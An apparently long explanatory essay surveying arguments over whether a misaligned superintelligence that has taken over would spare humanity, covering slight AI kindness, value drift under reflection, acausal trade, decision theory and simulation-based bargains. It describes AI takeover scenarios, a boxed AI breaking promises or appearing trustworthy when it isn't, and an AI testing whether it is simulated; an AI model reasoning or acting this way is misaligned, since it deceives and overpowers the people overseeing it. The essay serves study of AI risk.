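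Greenblatt has a related worry that an AI could know it slightly wanted humans alive and never get around to saving them. People and organisations almost never do well at tiny, low-resource priorities unlike anything else they are doing, because even a small task takes attention and organisation. He considers this outcome plausible but unlikely, since an AI running a vast industrial expansion might handle such side projects better than people do.

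### Rival claims

An AI that sets aside a share of its resources for minor concerns could still leave humans with too little. Another commenter on Greenblatt's notes suggested that it might care about a nearly endless list of other things as much as it cares about people. A month's delay uses up a quarter of a galaxy. With 20 billion galaxies in reach, a reserve of a billionth would cover 80 concerns of that size, and a reserve of a millionth would cover 80,000. If the list were longer than the reserve could cover and the AI divided the reserve evenly, no concern would get enough.

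A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay about sunlight imagined how the claims on an AI's charity might multiply. Humans beg GPT-100, a distant successor of today's models, to spare the Earth. It answers that the GPT-99s, GPT-98s and GPT-97s will then each want an Earth too, and that humans have no better claim than they do. Others objected that humans do have a special claim, because they started the line of AIs and already exist. The AI has to decide what happens to humans, but it can ignore most other things it might help.

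A single delay can also serve more than one concern. If the AI waits a month to get people into shelters, it can use the same month to rescue anything else that fits in them. Whole ecosystems don't fit, and a reader pointed out that an AI that cared about whales and chimpanzees as much as about humans would have to give up far more resources to carry out its plans. Greenblatt thought it more natural for an AI to care most about human preferences, but accepted the point. Still, on his estimate of the delay, preserving the Earth as a living planet would reduce the AI's resources by only about half a billionth, so an AI that reserved a billionth for living things in general could do it.

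An AI's slight wish to keep people alive might conflict with its other slight wishes for the Earth. The commenter with the peaches asked why an AI that acts on slight motives would act on the one people are hoping for. It might have an equally slight wish to make the Earth beautiful, maximise its economy or fill it with law-abiding minds, and acting on any of these could kill everyone. Greenblatt replied that an AI can put the planet to some other use and still use few resources to keep its people alive elsewhere. His answer works if the competing motive is about the planet, but not if it is about the people, such as a wish to replace them with something more law-abiding.

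### What the AI would do for people

Soares doubts that an AI would care about people in a way that did them much good. His exchange with Christiano took place under his essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), which argues that wishing strange minds well on their own terms is a human value that an AI won't acquire automatically. There he grants that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying existing people's preferences in precisely the right way, those people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future, but he expects the AI to do it in some other way.

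He doesn't think humans would do it for fish. If he could satisfy the preferences of every fish for $5, he might pay. He wouldn't if he could instead spend the $5 on satisfying them in a way that eventually led the fish to become something greater and learn the meaning of friendship, because that fits better with his other values. An agent can therefore refuse to spend even a trillionth of its wealth on one project because a similar project is better. An AI with money to spend on humans might be able to get a version of humanity it liked more for the same price.

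Soares also imagines an AI that spends its trillionth on granting people's wishes, after which only the most careful and conscientious stay alive and well. Babies are another difficulty, since an AI that wants to satisfy a baby's preferences has to decide whether to let it grow up. Soares thinks the right target is something like people's "extrapolated volition", meaning what they would want if they knew more, had thought for longer and were more the people they wished to be. An AI could instead aim at what people say they want, what their behaviour suggests they want, or what they want before thinking it through. He believes a superintelligence could work out which of these aims people would endorse, but sees no reason for it to choose that one.

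Christiano thinks ordinary people would treat the fish differently, and would try something else if the creatures they were helping hated the help. He allows that some utilitarians, who want to maximise total wellbeing, might carry on with an improvement that its beneficiaries considered as bad as murder, but he regards them as unusual. He describes a weaker species discussing the approaching humans. One member hopes that humans, who would gain nothing by killing them, will leave them a trillionth of the universe and let them get on with their lives. Another is sure that the humans will remake their society in some way that is as bad as death. Christiano thinks the pessimist is wrong, because people who try to respect someone's preferences usually think about autonomy and self-determination too. They can also tell that someone objects to being killed without extrapolating that person's volition.

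Soares replied that he had been picturing creatures who don't object. Their preferences aren't very consistent, and they agree to every step but end up somewhere they would have rejected if asked at the start. He compared them to teenagers with foolish philosophies, some of whom would commit to those philosophies for life if they had the power.

Another reader pointed out that someone who worries about harming creatures in this way can simply leave them alone. Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the discussion, proposed strict non-intervention as a first approximation to this kind of care: treat people and their surroundings as a sealed system, give it some computing power and let it run. An AI whose industry was about to boil the oceans would have to move people to safety before leaving them alone, but that requires much less philosophical work than deciding what everyone would want after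 centuries of thought.

Christiano has the stronger argument if the only question is whether people live. The danger Soares describes comes from an AI that gives people too much power too soon, which would harm most of its victims without killing them. One reader thought the wish to keep living was so simple and deeply rooted that almost any measure of human preferences would detect it. But the same reader noted that people do a lot to protect endangered species and almost nothing for individual animals. An AI with that attitude could keep a breeding population of humans and let the other eight billion die.

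### From killing to warping

The exchange changed Soares's mind a little. He had guessed that the ways of caring about weak beings were so varied that people would end up dead, though he wasn't sure he would put this above 90%. By the end he had moved somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep the humans who already exist and warp them in a direction it preferred. Christiano had persuaded him that random drives might commonly settle into preferences about existing beings, and Soares thought this supported a probability of at least one in a thousand. He said he didn't know what he would eventually conclude.

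Slight care may not reduce the number of deaths. By Greenblatt's definition of death, an AI that warped everybody thoroughly enough would have killed them all. Another participant expected to be less strict, and thought that even humans an AI had optimised to its own tastes would probably still be people in the ways that matter.

If an AI can pick up a trace of human kindness, it may also pick up traces of other human motives. A reader asked why an AI that gave a trillionth of its concern to protecting the weak wouldn't give another trillionth to enjoying its enemies' suffering or exercising arbitrary power. The reader thought they might prefer a quick death to the combined result of those desires. Christiano replied that he had never ruled out such an AI and was disputing only the claim that an AI would be indifferent.

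In the 2025 supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares centre their argument on distortion. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI has millions or billions of preferences, and that one of these leads it to spend a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". They still think the hope is probably an illusion, because the AI's other preferences would affect how it acted on that one. Humans, for example, want to preserve nature but also hate suffering. If they could do anything they liked, they might get rid of the mosquitoes that kill children, or at least anaesthetise animals that larvae are eating alive. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI that wanted to preserve humans would also want to change them.

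They also distinguish between an AI that has all of humanity's values at a low weight and an AI that has only some of them. An AI with all of them might eventually give people a good future, once it had satisfied its stronger desires. An AI with only some might leave out something essential. For example, if it had every human value except the love of novelty, it could make people repeat the same perfect day forever.

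### Seven ways to give people what they want

Yudkowsky and Soares say that even without distortion, an AI could interpret "free people getting what they want" in many ways. They give seven examples as illustrations, not predictions. They don't sort the examples by whether anyone would survive, but this is fairly clear in most cases.

| What the AI does | What goes wrong | Do people survive? |
|---|---|---|
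| Grants any wish that anyone makes | Somebody wishes for humanity's destruction | No |
| Keeps people apart and grants them limited wishes | All but the most cautious ruin their minds or their lives | Many do |
| Builds a small world that satisfies all their present desires | It satisfies spite and vengeance along with love | Yes, with much cruelty |
| Governs by the values of the 2020s | Humanity grows wiser but the rules never change | Yes |
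| Lets humanity develop, but steers it | People gradually become what the AI prefers | At first |
| Counts nearly all animals equally as people | It builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals | Perhaps not |
| Uploads everyone and leaves them alone | Whoever masters the system first rules it forever | Only as uploads |

Everyone is certain to die in only one of the seven cases on the list. The list is good evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion that very few kinds of slight care lead to a wonderful future, but much weaker evidence that slight care leaves everybody dead. They consider even a terrarium of happy humans a narrow and unlikely outcome, but it is narrower than survival alone because it requires the humans to be happy.

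The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It suggests that if AIs endorse human welfare even slightly, humanity will probably lose control of its future permanently but avoid extinction. Only the fairly modest resources left to humans would limit their quality of life. This depends on human survival taking only matter or computing power from the AIs, and not slowing their technological development. According to the essay, the remaining danger of extinction comes during the transition, before the AIs' technology has matured.

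An AI's care for people is most likely to be fatal to them if the AI would be satisfied with any good substitute. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes compared this to a child who wants a pet and is content with a plush toy. In the discussion after Christiano and Soares's exchange, another writer argued that people usually treat the things they love this way. Someone who loves their country's culture and could rewrite every detail of it might improve it until nothing of the original was left. Dog lovers might make dogs tidier, prettier and more obedient until the animals were no longer really dogs.

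The same writer admitted that friendship is a large exception, since most people wouldn't want to take their friends apart and rebuild them to a better design. But he thought an AI would care about humans more the way people care about dogs or cultures. His reason was that human friendship developed under constant pressure from friends who objected to bad treatment, and developers can't correct an AI's values nearly as closely. Christiano defines kindness as concern for what existing beings want, so replacing them wouldn't satisfy it. The narrow-target argument is a reason to doubt human survival mainly because it implies that an AI is less likely to develop that kind of concern.

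### Whether care survives reflection

An AI might begin with the right kind of care and then lose it. Oliver Habryka finds it plausible, though unlikely, that an AI of roughly human ability would care about existing beings much as people do. He doesn't expect that care to last once the AI becomes far more powerful and revises its concepts.

Habryka compares kindness to the wish for a continuous life with a good past and a good future. That wish is clear enough for someone who has one body and one set of memories, but it becomes hard to apply once people can copy themselves, change their memories and run slightly altered versions of their own minds. Kindness might become unclear in the same way. A kind agent powerful enough to create any mind it liked would have to decide whether the minds that already exist deserve special treatment. Habryka thinks it more likely than not that he himself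 would eventually give no special weight to beings that happened to be alive in 2022. An AI that still cared about something human-like might prefer an exaggerated ideal to actual people. He speculates that for a language model, this could be a mind much better than any person at producing internet text.

Christiano reads this as a claim about impartiality. An agent that treats existing creatures exactly like possible ones, and won't spare even a trillionth of its resources for those already alive, behaves like a utilitarian maximiser. Few people think that way, and he expects most would doubt that enough reflection would lead them to. He also points out that kindness is hard to separate from the thought that one could have been in the weaker party's position, which gives people another reason to stay kind.

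Habryka rejects the description because people gave up the gods of the sky without becoming harsh maximisers. He expects "agent", "existing", "weak" and "preferences" to turn out to be confused concepts, as "gods" did. For example, he doesn't really know what it means for a rat to want something.

Habryka is right that someone can lose a concern without overriding it, but his comparison with gods is limited. The gods people stopped making offerings to didn't exist, whereas humans will still exist after the AI has revised its concepts, and unlike rats they can say that they don't want to die. For Habryka's argument to predict their deaths, whatever replaces the AI's old idea of kindness must give them less than a billionth of the AI's resources, or less than a trillionth if survival as uploads is enough. He has shown that the replacement is hard to predict, which makes it difficult to be confident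 either that humans will get that much or that they won't.

Impartial maximisers may also not be rare among the people who develop AI. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, claims that a large fraction of them hold or lean towards a utilitarian view, which aims to maximise total wellbeing across all sentient beings. If so, Christiano's appeal to what normal people think may be a poor guide to the values developers try to give their systems. A misaligned AI has by definition failed to acquire the values its makers intended, but it could still have picked up some of their habits of moral reasoning.

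An AI may also have some control over how it changes. One participant argued that an AI with any trace of kindness would foresee a horrifying result and steer its own reflection towards something recognisably kind. Habryka replied that the result wouldn't horrify the AI. He expects that he and the AI would each be happy with their own conclusions after long reflection, but that he would be horrified by the AI's. He has already had this experience with many effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and who came to believe that only pleasure and suffering matter. He found the process of reflection that led them there deeply horrifying, but they did not.

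Another reader thought Habryka was wrong to imagine kindness as something an agent maximises. A nice person doesn't search for the nicest possible action in the universe, and doesn't want to. If an AI's kindness works like that, the AI may never optimise for its concept of kindness hard enough to make the concept break down, and its kindness may help guide how its other values develop.

Reflection could also change the form of an AI's care. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes gave about a 50% chance that AIs able to reason about their own goals will end up effectively maximising whichever motive is strongest. An AI has some reason to make its goals stable, and this might favour a single dominant motive over a mix of several. Slight care for humans would then stop influencing what the AI does, even if the AI never decided that it had been wrong to care about them.

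Much depends on when the AI has to decide. Greenblatt notes that many people or aliens will probably make trades or binding commitments before they finish reflecting, so preferences that wouldn't have survived reflection could still have lasting effects. An AI that expands quickly has to choose within months whether to shelter people, perhaps long before it has settled what it values. If it suspects it might later want them alive, it has a reason to wait, because it can't reverse their deaths and would lose very little by delaying a month. But it could keep the option open just as well by scanning people's brains and storing the scans, and if it never ran the scans, those people would be dead.

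## How could acausal trade pay an AI to spare humans?

An AI that doesn't care about people might still spare them if someone gave it something it wanted in return. The people in its power couldn't make that trade, because it can take whatever they own. But in a history where alignment succeeded, humans would have a universe's worth of resources, and they might use some of them to further the AI's goals in return for it sparing people in the history where alignment failed. The two sides could never communicate, so each would have to act on a prediction of what the other would do, and philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent would do that.

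### Choosing when someone has predicted the choice

The disagreement goes back to Newcomb's problem. A player faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take both or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the player to take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty.

Causal decision theory is the rule of choosing an act by what it will cause. The player's choice can't change what is already in the opaque box, so a causal reasoner takes both boxes and gets $1,000 more, whatever the opaque box contains. The predictor usually predicts this, so causal reasoners win about $11,000 on average, while players who take only the opaque box average $990,000.

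Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, argue for taking one box. They think an agent should treat its choice as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. By modelling the player, the predictor has in effect computed the same function, so her prediction matches the player's choice. In the same way, two calculators on opposite sides of the globe both give 7,336 for 6,288 plus 1,048, although neither affects the other. Functional decision theory is a kind of logical decision theory, whose followers choose as if they were settling the output of their decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it.

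The same reasoning applies to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. They sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $1,000,000 each, and if both defect, they get $1,000 each. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and her twin gets nothing. A causal reasoner defects, because that earns her an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons identically, and each leaves with $1,000. A functional reasoner cooperates, because she knows that her twin will reach whatever conclusion she does. Their cooperation is a simple acausal trade, since each twin gives up $1,000 and gains $1,000,000 from someone she can't communicate with.

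Evidential decision theory, the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news, also favours taking one box and cooperating. But its followers can be misled by mere correlations. In an imagined case where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, they avoid smoking because starting would be bad news about their health. A follower of functional decision theory smokes, because the lesion, unlike the predictor, doesn't contain a model of her decision.

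Many philosophers still side with causal decision theory. Caspar Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, cites a survey on Newcomb's problem in which about 30% of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 20% favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both. Defenders of two-boxing say that the problem rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor rewards people for what they take, regardless of how they decide, and that anyone can take one box.

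Yudkowsky and Soares's theory has a gap that matters for acausal trade. If a decision procedure leads to taking one box, that result is logically necessary, like the answer to a sum. To consider taking both, the player has to ask what would follow if the procedure gave a different answer, and they admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this. An exact twin would fairly obviously make the same choice as the agent. But if a stranger has only a rough model of the agent, it is much harder to say how far the stranger's behaviour depends on the agent's choice.

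They also discuss a problem by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce this but detects lies with 99% accuracy. A causal reasoner wouldn't pay, because once she reached the city she would have nothing to gain by it. The driver can tell, and leaves her to die. A functional reasoner would pay, so she gets the ride.

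### Why an AI wouldn't repay its makers

Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, argues that an AI that follows logical decision theory wouldn't reward its makers after taking over, even though it couldn't have taken over unless somebody built it. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker can tell in advance whether the hitchhiker will pay for the ride, and Soares argues that humanity can't make that kind of prediction about an AI.

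For a bargain to work between agents that follow logical decision theory, each side's act must depend on what the other would do. These agents don't value cooperation for its own sake, and without that dependence they would lose by cooperating. Soares imagines a version of Newcomb's problem in which someone called Omicron fills both boxes without predicting anything, and there the agents take both. They also defect in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma if the other player is only a rock that somebody has labelled "cooperate". But the dependence can be weak. With the usual prizes in Newcomb's problem, taking one box is worthwhile if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

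Soares allows that an agent might cooperate with the rock in one case, if most of the other agents it expected to meet would punish it for not cooperating. He doubts that the universe contains enough wealthy agents who would do this to make exploiting humans a mistake.

He then imagines people who have an AI locked in a box and offer to release it in return for half the universe. They inspect its code, only partly understand it, and guess that there is a 50% chance it will keep its word. They prefer a quarter of the universe in expectation to waiting for the next AI, so they let it out. But they would also have released a treacherous AI that looked the same to them. Keeping its promise therefore doesn't help the AI get released, and it gets twice as much if it breaks its promise.

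The AI has some reason to make itself easy to understand, so that people can see it would keep the deal, but it has a stronger reason to look trustworthy when it isn't. For the bargain to be real, people would have to release the AI only if its distant future self would keep the deal. Soares suspects that anyone who understood a mind that well could build an aligned AI and wouldn't need to bargain.

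Other AIs could also undercut the humans. A commenter on Soares's essay described a locked-up AI that wants paperclips and another that wants staples, which the humans would release if the first refused their terms. The humans demand half the universe from either. The first AI can refuse on the understanding that the second, once released, will make three-quarters of the universe into paperclips and a quarter into staples. Both AIs then get more than if the first had accepted the humans' terms, and the humans get nothing.

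Another commenter objected that much of the essay is about winning half the universe, while people need only a tiny fraction of it to survive. If the AI thought there was even a slight chance that its release had depended on its giving something in return, that might justify giving up a little. Soares estimates that to refuse even a single star, the AI would need about 75 coin tosses' worth of evidence that the humans' decision hadn't depended on its own. He thinks it could get this by scanning their brains to see that they never looked in the right place. Sparing humanity involves a larger loss than one star, so the AI would need less certainty. If it would lose between one part in a hundred million and one part in 66 billion, 27 to 36 coin tosses' worth would be enough. For people who can't read the network at all, Soares is probably right that the AI could become that sure.

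### A deal with the worlds where alignment worked

A commenter on Soares's essay suggested that an AI could instead trade with humans in other branches, the parallel histories that exist under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. In branches where alignment succeeded, people would have superintelligent help in working out what other AIs would do. They could then reward only the kinds of AI that would spare people, which humans releasing an AI today can't do.

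Matolcsi defends a version of this deal in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. In the comments, Soares restated it as an exchange in which the survivors of successful worlds spend a share *g* of their universe on the AI's goals, and the AI gives up a share *c* of its own universe to spare people. The deal also depends on the weight, or measure, of each kind of world. Let successful worlds have measure *p* and failed worlds 1 − *p*, leaving out every other kind.

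An AI with linear returns that refuses the deal gets the whole universe in failed worlds and nothing in successful ones, for a total of 1 − *p*. If it accepts, it gets (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) in failed worlds and *pg* in successful ones. It therefore gains only if

*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *c*.

Suppose the AI loses one part in a hundred million by sparing people. It would lose about as much by delaying its expansion for four months if its rivals were 100 million light years away.

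| Measure of successful worlds (*p*) | What survivors must pay, at least (*g*) |
|---|---|
| One in ten | 0.000009% of their universe |
| One in a million | 1% of their universe |
| One in a billion | Ten universes |

In the last case no payment is large enough. Even if the survivors gave up everything they had, the AI would get back only a tenth of what it lost.

The trade becomes impossible when *p* falls below roughly *c*, so a rescue that takes less from the AI can work with fewer survivors. If the AI has no rivals, a month's delay loses it only one part in 66 billion of its universe. If one world in a billion succeeded, its survivors could compensate the AI with about 1.5% of their universe. They would need 15% if only one in ten billion succeeded, a rate Greenblatt described as "rough from a trade perspective".

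One commenter on Matolcsi's essay assumed that alignment succeeds in 10% of worlds, and calculated that survivors would have to make ten planets of paperclips for each planet of humans spared. By the formula above, the AI breaks even at nine. Another commenter compared the trade to Alice and Bob settling a fight over a pie in advance. If Bob has a small chance of winning, he can expect a share of the pie about equal to that chance. Similarly, survivors who offered their whole universe could get at most a share *p*/(1 − *p*) of the AI's universe. If alignment succeeds in one world in a million, that share is about a millionth, or a hundred times what the rescue requires in the table.

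The AI also has to care about what happens in other worlds. If it only wants paperclips in its own galaxy, or only wants to protect its reward signal, the survivors have nothing to offer it in this kind of trade. Matolcsi would also make the offer inside simulations, so an AI might accept because it thinks it could be in one.

### Why humans might want the deal

If humans had linear returns too, they would turn the deal down. The AI accepts only if it gains more resources across all the worlds than it loses, and the extra comes from humans. Suppose one world in ten succeeds and its survivors give the AI a ten-millionth of their universe. Averaged over all worlds, humans give up a hundred-millionth of a universe and the AI gives up slightly less. Humans can't use much of what the AI gives up, because it is lost through delay.

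But many people care far more about whether humanity survives than about owning one more galaxy. Someone might think that keeping today's people alive in a failed world is worth 1% as much as a human civilisation filling the universe. With the numbers above, they would value the lives saved about 900,000 times as highly as the resources given up. The ratio is this high because of diminishing returns, since a civilisation that filled the universe would hardly miss a ten-millionth of it.

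In a comment on Soares's essay, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy described an extreme form of these values. Kosoy would choose a guaranteed utopia of 100 million people, including Kosoy and Kosoy's loved ones, over a 99% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of any outcome, however good. Soares guessed that one big universe would be more than twice as good as two small ones, because people can have more fun together than apart. Anyone who agrees with him has increasing returns and should refuse the trade. Kosoy's preference also doesn't imply that the survivors would make the trade once they were safe.

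Trade is also easier if the AI has diminishing returns to resources, because it then gains a lot from even a small share of a world where it would otherwise have nothing. Suppose the AI values its resources in each world by their square root. If one world in a million succeeds and a rescue takes a hundred-millionth of the AI's resources, the survivors need to give it only 0.0025% of their universe, compared with 1% without diminishing returns. If only one world in a billion succeeds, even their whole universe wouldn't be enough.

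### When nobody knows what the AI wanted

Soares objected that the survivors wouldn't know whom to pay. Perhaps 1% of worlds succeed, another 1% contain an AI that makes paperclips, another 1% one that makes giant gold obelisks, and so on. People in a successful world would struggle to work out which AI had killed their counterparts. If they spread their payments over every possible goal, each AI would apparently get too little to bother sparing humans.

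Matolcsi answers that each AI also occupies only a small part of the failed worlds. Suppose one world in ten succeeds, and the failed worlds are divided equally among AIs with 100 different goals. The survivors set aside a ten-millionth of their universe and devote a hundredth of that to each goal.

| | One goal in all failed worlds | 100 equally common goals |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of failed worlds with a paperclip AI | 0.9 | 0.009 |
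| What that AI loses by sparing people | 9 × 10⁻⁹ | 9 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| What survivors pay it | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁰ |

In both cases, the paperclip AI gains ten units for every nine it loses, because adding more goals reduces its gains and losses by the same factor. The survivors could also spend everything on one goal picked at random, which would give each AI the same amount on average.

They do have to estimate how common each goal is, which Matolcsi thinks they could do by simulating the creation of many AIs. If they believed that paperclip AIs were half as common as they really are, they would pay those AIs half as much as they should, and a deal that was only just worthwhile would fail. Paying several times the minimum would guard against such errors. They would also have to find out which AIs would have spared people, and pay only for those AIs' goals. If they paid for every goal regardless, like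 the rock with "cooperate" written on it, the payment would give an AI no reason to spare people.

Soares had argued that the survivors would waste most of what they offer on plausible AIs that never existed in any branch. After a private discussion with Matolcsi, he conceded that this was wrong, as long as AIs can't tell that the goals the survivors sample differ from those that really arise. The many-goals objection therefore seems to show at most that the survivors would have to offer more, to the extent that they misjudge the mix of goals.

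Some goals may be too terrible for the survivors to support at all. Matolcsi suggests looking for an acceptable substitute. An AI that loved hunting foxes could have 30 planets instead of ten if it hunted only robot foxes that feel nothing. If no substitute would satisfy an AI, it would have no reason to make the deal.

### Worlds that exist and worlds that might have existed

An AI that has taken over knows that alignment failed in its own world. It could still trade with human survivors in branches where alignment succeeded, if such branches exist, because the paperclips those survivors make are as real as any others. The AI only has to care about those paperclips and accept that its decision whether to spare humans can matter to what the survivors do.

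Such partners could exist in several kinds of universe. Besides the branches in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, Oesterheld mentions a universe that is infinite in space, one that repeatedly expands and collapses, and the separate universes of eternal inflation, a theory in which new regions of space keep forming with different physical properties. The infinite universe is probably the least exotic. In 2003, the physicist Max Tegmark described it as the simplest and most popular cosmological model of the time. By contrast, informal polls of physicists found that between 10% and 50% accepted many-worlds.

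Alignment may also fail in every branch, perhaps because the problem was always too hard for humans. In that case, the AI could once have thought a successful civilisation possible, but none would ever exist to reward it for sparing humans.

Oesterheld uses a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging to explain what trading with such a partner would involve. Omega, a perfectly reliable predictor, flips a coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the player $10,000 only if it predicts that the player would have paid the $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks for the money.

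Before the flip, a player benefits from promising to pay, since half of $10,000 minus half of $100 is an average gain of $4,950. After tails, paying only loses the player $100. An updateless agent pays anyway, because it follows the plan that looked best before it learned how the coin landed, even though it could have received the $10,000 only if the coin had landed heads. An updateless AI might spare people for the same reason. In the inequality above, *p* would then be the probability of success that the AI would have assigned before it saw any evidence.

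Readers of Matolcsi's essay disagreed about whether this makes sense. One cared only about the real world and thought it a mistake to act as if imaginary worlds mattered. Another found that position puzzling, because it means a person would sometimes want to bind their later self, who knows more. The first answered that the later self faces different incentives. In the desert, the hitchhiker was better off if the driver expected her to pay, but once she is at the cash machine in the city, she is better off not paying.

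Someone who accepts updatelessness still has to decide how much knowledge to set aside. In a passage that a commenter quoted under Soares's essay, Christiano asks whether he should reason from what he knew in 2012, or in 2011, or from a point before he knew his own values or even basic arithmetic. An AI faces the same choice. If it goes back only to the end of its training, it may already be sure that alignment would fail, and then a merely possible civilisation can't offer it anything. Such a civilisation becomes a possible trading partner again if the AI goes back far enough to be unsure.

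A causal reasoner could start to behave like an updateless agent in some cases. If it expects somebody to copy or predict it later, it has a causal reason to change its decision rule now. Oesterheld points out that this reason covers only copies and predictions based on the agent after the change. Branches where alignment succeeded would usually have split off before the AI in a failed branch existed, so changing its decision rule for this reason wouldn't lead the AI to trade with them.

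### Cooperation without prediction

Oesterheld proposed another way for agents that never meet to benefit each other. He called it multiverse-wide superrationality, and researchers now usually call it evidential cooperation in large worlds. It depends on similarity between agents and doesn't require either side to model the other in detail.

He illustrates it with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each receive a letter offering a choice between cooperating, which gives every other player $2, and defecting, which gives the player $5. Defecting earns a player more whatever the others do, but everyone gets $38 if all cooperate and only $5 if all defect. A player who expects the others to reason much as she does should cooperate, because her own cooperation is evidence that they will too.

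In a large enough universe, many agents with different goals would be making similar decisions. Each could sometimes help another's goals a great deal at little loss to its own. A misaligned AI might reason that if it helps others in this way, other powerful agents probably do too, and some of them will make the things it wants. If some of those agents care about weaker species, sparing humans would be one way for the AI to help them.

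For two agents in the same position, Oesterheld works out how large the benefit must be. An agent should cooperate if

benefit received > benefit forgone / (*P*(C|C) − *P*(C|D)),

where *P*(C|C) is the chance that the other agent cooperates if this one does, and *P*(C|D) is the chance that it cooperates if this one defects. If those chances are 80% and 20%, the benefit must be at least five-thirds of what the agent gives up. If they are 51% and 50%, it must be a hundred times as much. Weak similarity can therefore be enough when helping is very cheap, as sparing humans seems to be.

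In the usual kind of acausal trade, each side helps the other only if it predicts that the other would help in return. This can send both into an endless loop of predicting each other's predictions, though Oesterheld notes that programs able to read each other's code can sometimes escape it. Evidential cooperation has no such loop, and the agent you help need not be the one who helps you. In one of Oesterheld's examples, players stand in a long line and each can benefit only the next. A player who doesn't know her place in the line should cooperate, because the player behind her is probably thinking the same way. Pretending to cooperate is pointless, since it would be evidence that the others are pretending too.

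Another of Oesterheld's examples resembles the position of an AI after a takeover. The leader of an advanced civilisation discovers a primitive one that can't defend itself, and advisers recommend destroying it for its resources. Most civilisations hide, so nobody knows which is the strongest. Oesterheld thinks the leader has good reason to spare the primitive civilisation if the civilisations' decisions are similar enough, because a stronger civilisation may be making the same decision about the leader's.

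Humans might not qualify for this protection. Oesterheld argues that an agent can safely exclude those who don't cooperate on this basis, since excluding them gives it no reason to fear being excluded itself. Hardly any humans cooperate on this basis. When Hofstadter tried a version of his game on 20 friends and colleagues, 14 defected, and several of the others cooperated for unrelated reasons. An AI that excluded humans would spare them only if agents it wanted to cooperate with cared what happened to humans.

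An agent that knows too much can also lose its reason to cooperate. In a variation of the letter game, a postal worker with an excellent prediction record tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Her own choice is no longer useful evidence about theirs, so she defects too, unless she is updateless, meaning she sticks to the plan she would have made before hearing the news. A superintelligence might similarly be able to work out what other agents will do, or learn that none is stronger than it is. Oesterheld thinks that AIs built around the same decision theory could make more similar choices than two humans would, but the intelligence that makes them reason alike may also leave them with less to learn from their own decisions. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), whose predecessor supported some of the early work, doesn't currently treat evidential cooperation as a research priority,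 according to CLR's *Overview*.

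## Could simulations persuade an AI that does not trade acausally?

An AI that follows causal decision theory would turn down every acausal trade, because nothing it does can cause a reward in a world it can't reach. It might still spare people if it suspected that its world was a simulation. Whoever was running the simulation could watch the AI and reward it for sparing people, so its choice would cause the reward.

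A variation on Newcomb's problem works the same way. Suppose the predictor runs a perfect copy of the player and watches what the copy chooses. If the player is the copy, taking only the opaque box puts $1,000,000 in it for the original. If she is the original, taking only that box loses her $1,000. So if she can't tell which she is, cares about the original's winnings, and thinks there is more than about one chance in a thousand that she is the copy, she has a causal reason to take only the opaque box.

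The earliest application of the idea to AI takeover that Matolcsi knows of is a 2007 post by Rolf Nelson on SL4, an early message board about advanced AI. In Nelson's version, the simulators reward an AI directly for sharing with humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later mentioned the idea briefly in *Superintelligence* (2014), calling it "anthropic capture". Anthropic reasoning is reasoning about which of many possible observers one might be. An AI that is unsure whether it is in a simulation might try to please whoever could be simulating it, even if no simulator exists. Matolcsi says nothing in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* is new, but he had not found the argument written up as a concrete proposal.

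### Ten planets or a server

Suppose humans align a superintelligence and come to control a large part of the universe. In Matolcsi's plan, they use a small fraction of their resources to simulate many societies about to build powerful AI. Each simulation only has to convince an AI that is just clever enough to take over and hasn't yet built far more powerful successors. If computer simulations aren't good enough, the humans could use real planets, let life evolve there until it builds AI, and surround each planet with fake stars.

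When a misaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, the humans watch what it does. To pass, it must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must also rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. An AI that passes gets ten planets in the real universe, which it can use as it likes as long as it doesn't torture anyone. An AI that harms people, or investigates whether it is in a simulation before it has rewritten its code, gets at most a server to run on.

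The AI has to bind itself early because it could otherwise leave people alone until it was sure its world was real, and then kill them. A commenter on the essay pointed out that such an AI would lose something by holding back early but could still take Earth's sunlight later. Once an AI has bound itself, it is free to conquer the universe. As its territory grows, it will find it less and less plausible that anyone would simulate so much, but by then it can't go back on its commitment. Making a commitment that lasts is a hard technical problem, so Matolcsi gives the AI as much time as it needs. He thinks it would have to solve much the same problem anyway before it could safely build smarter successors.

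Matolcsi would also adjust the reward according to how the AI treated humans. An AI would get two planets if it left only some people alive and free, or if it killed everyone but ran their uploads. It could get twenty if it left everyone alone and also improved life on Earth in ways its inhabitants didn't really object to. Each death during the takeover would reduce the reward. He doesn't expect this to prevent much violence, because an AI racing against rivals has far more to gain by winning than it could lose in planets.

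### An AI that wants as much matter as possible

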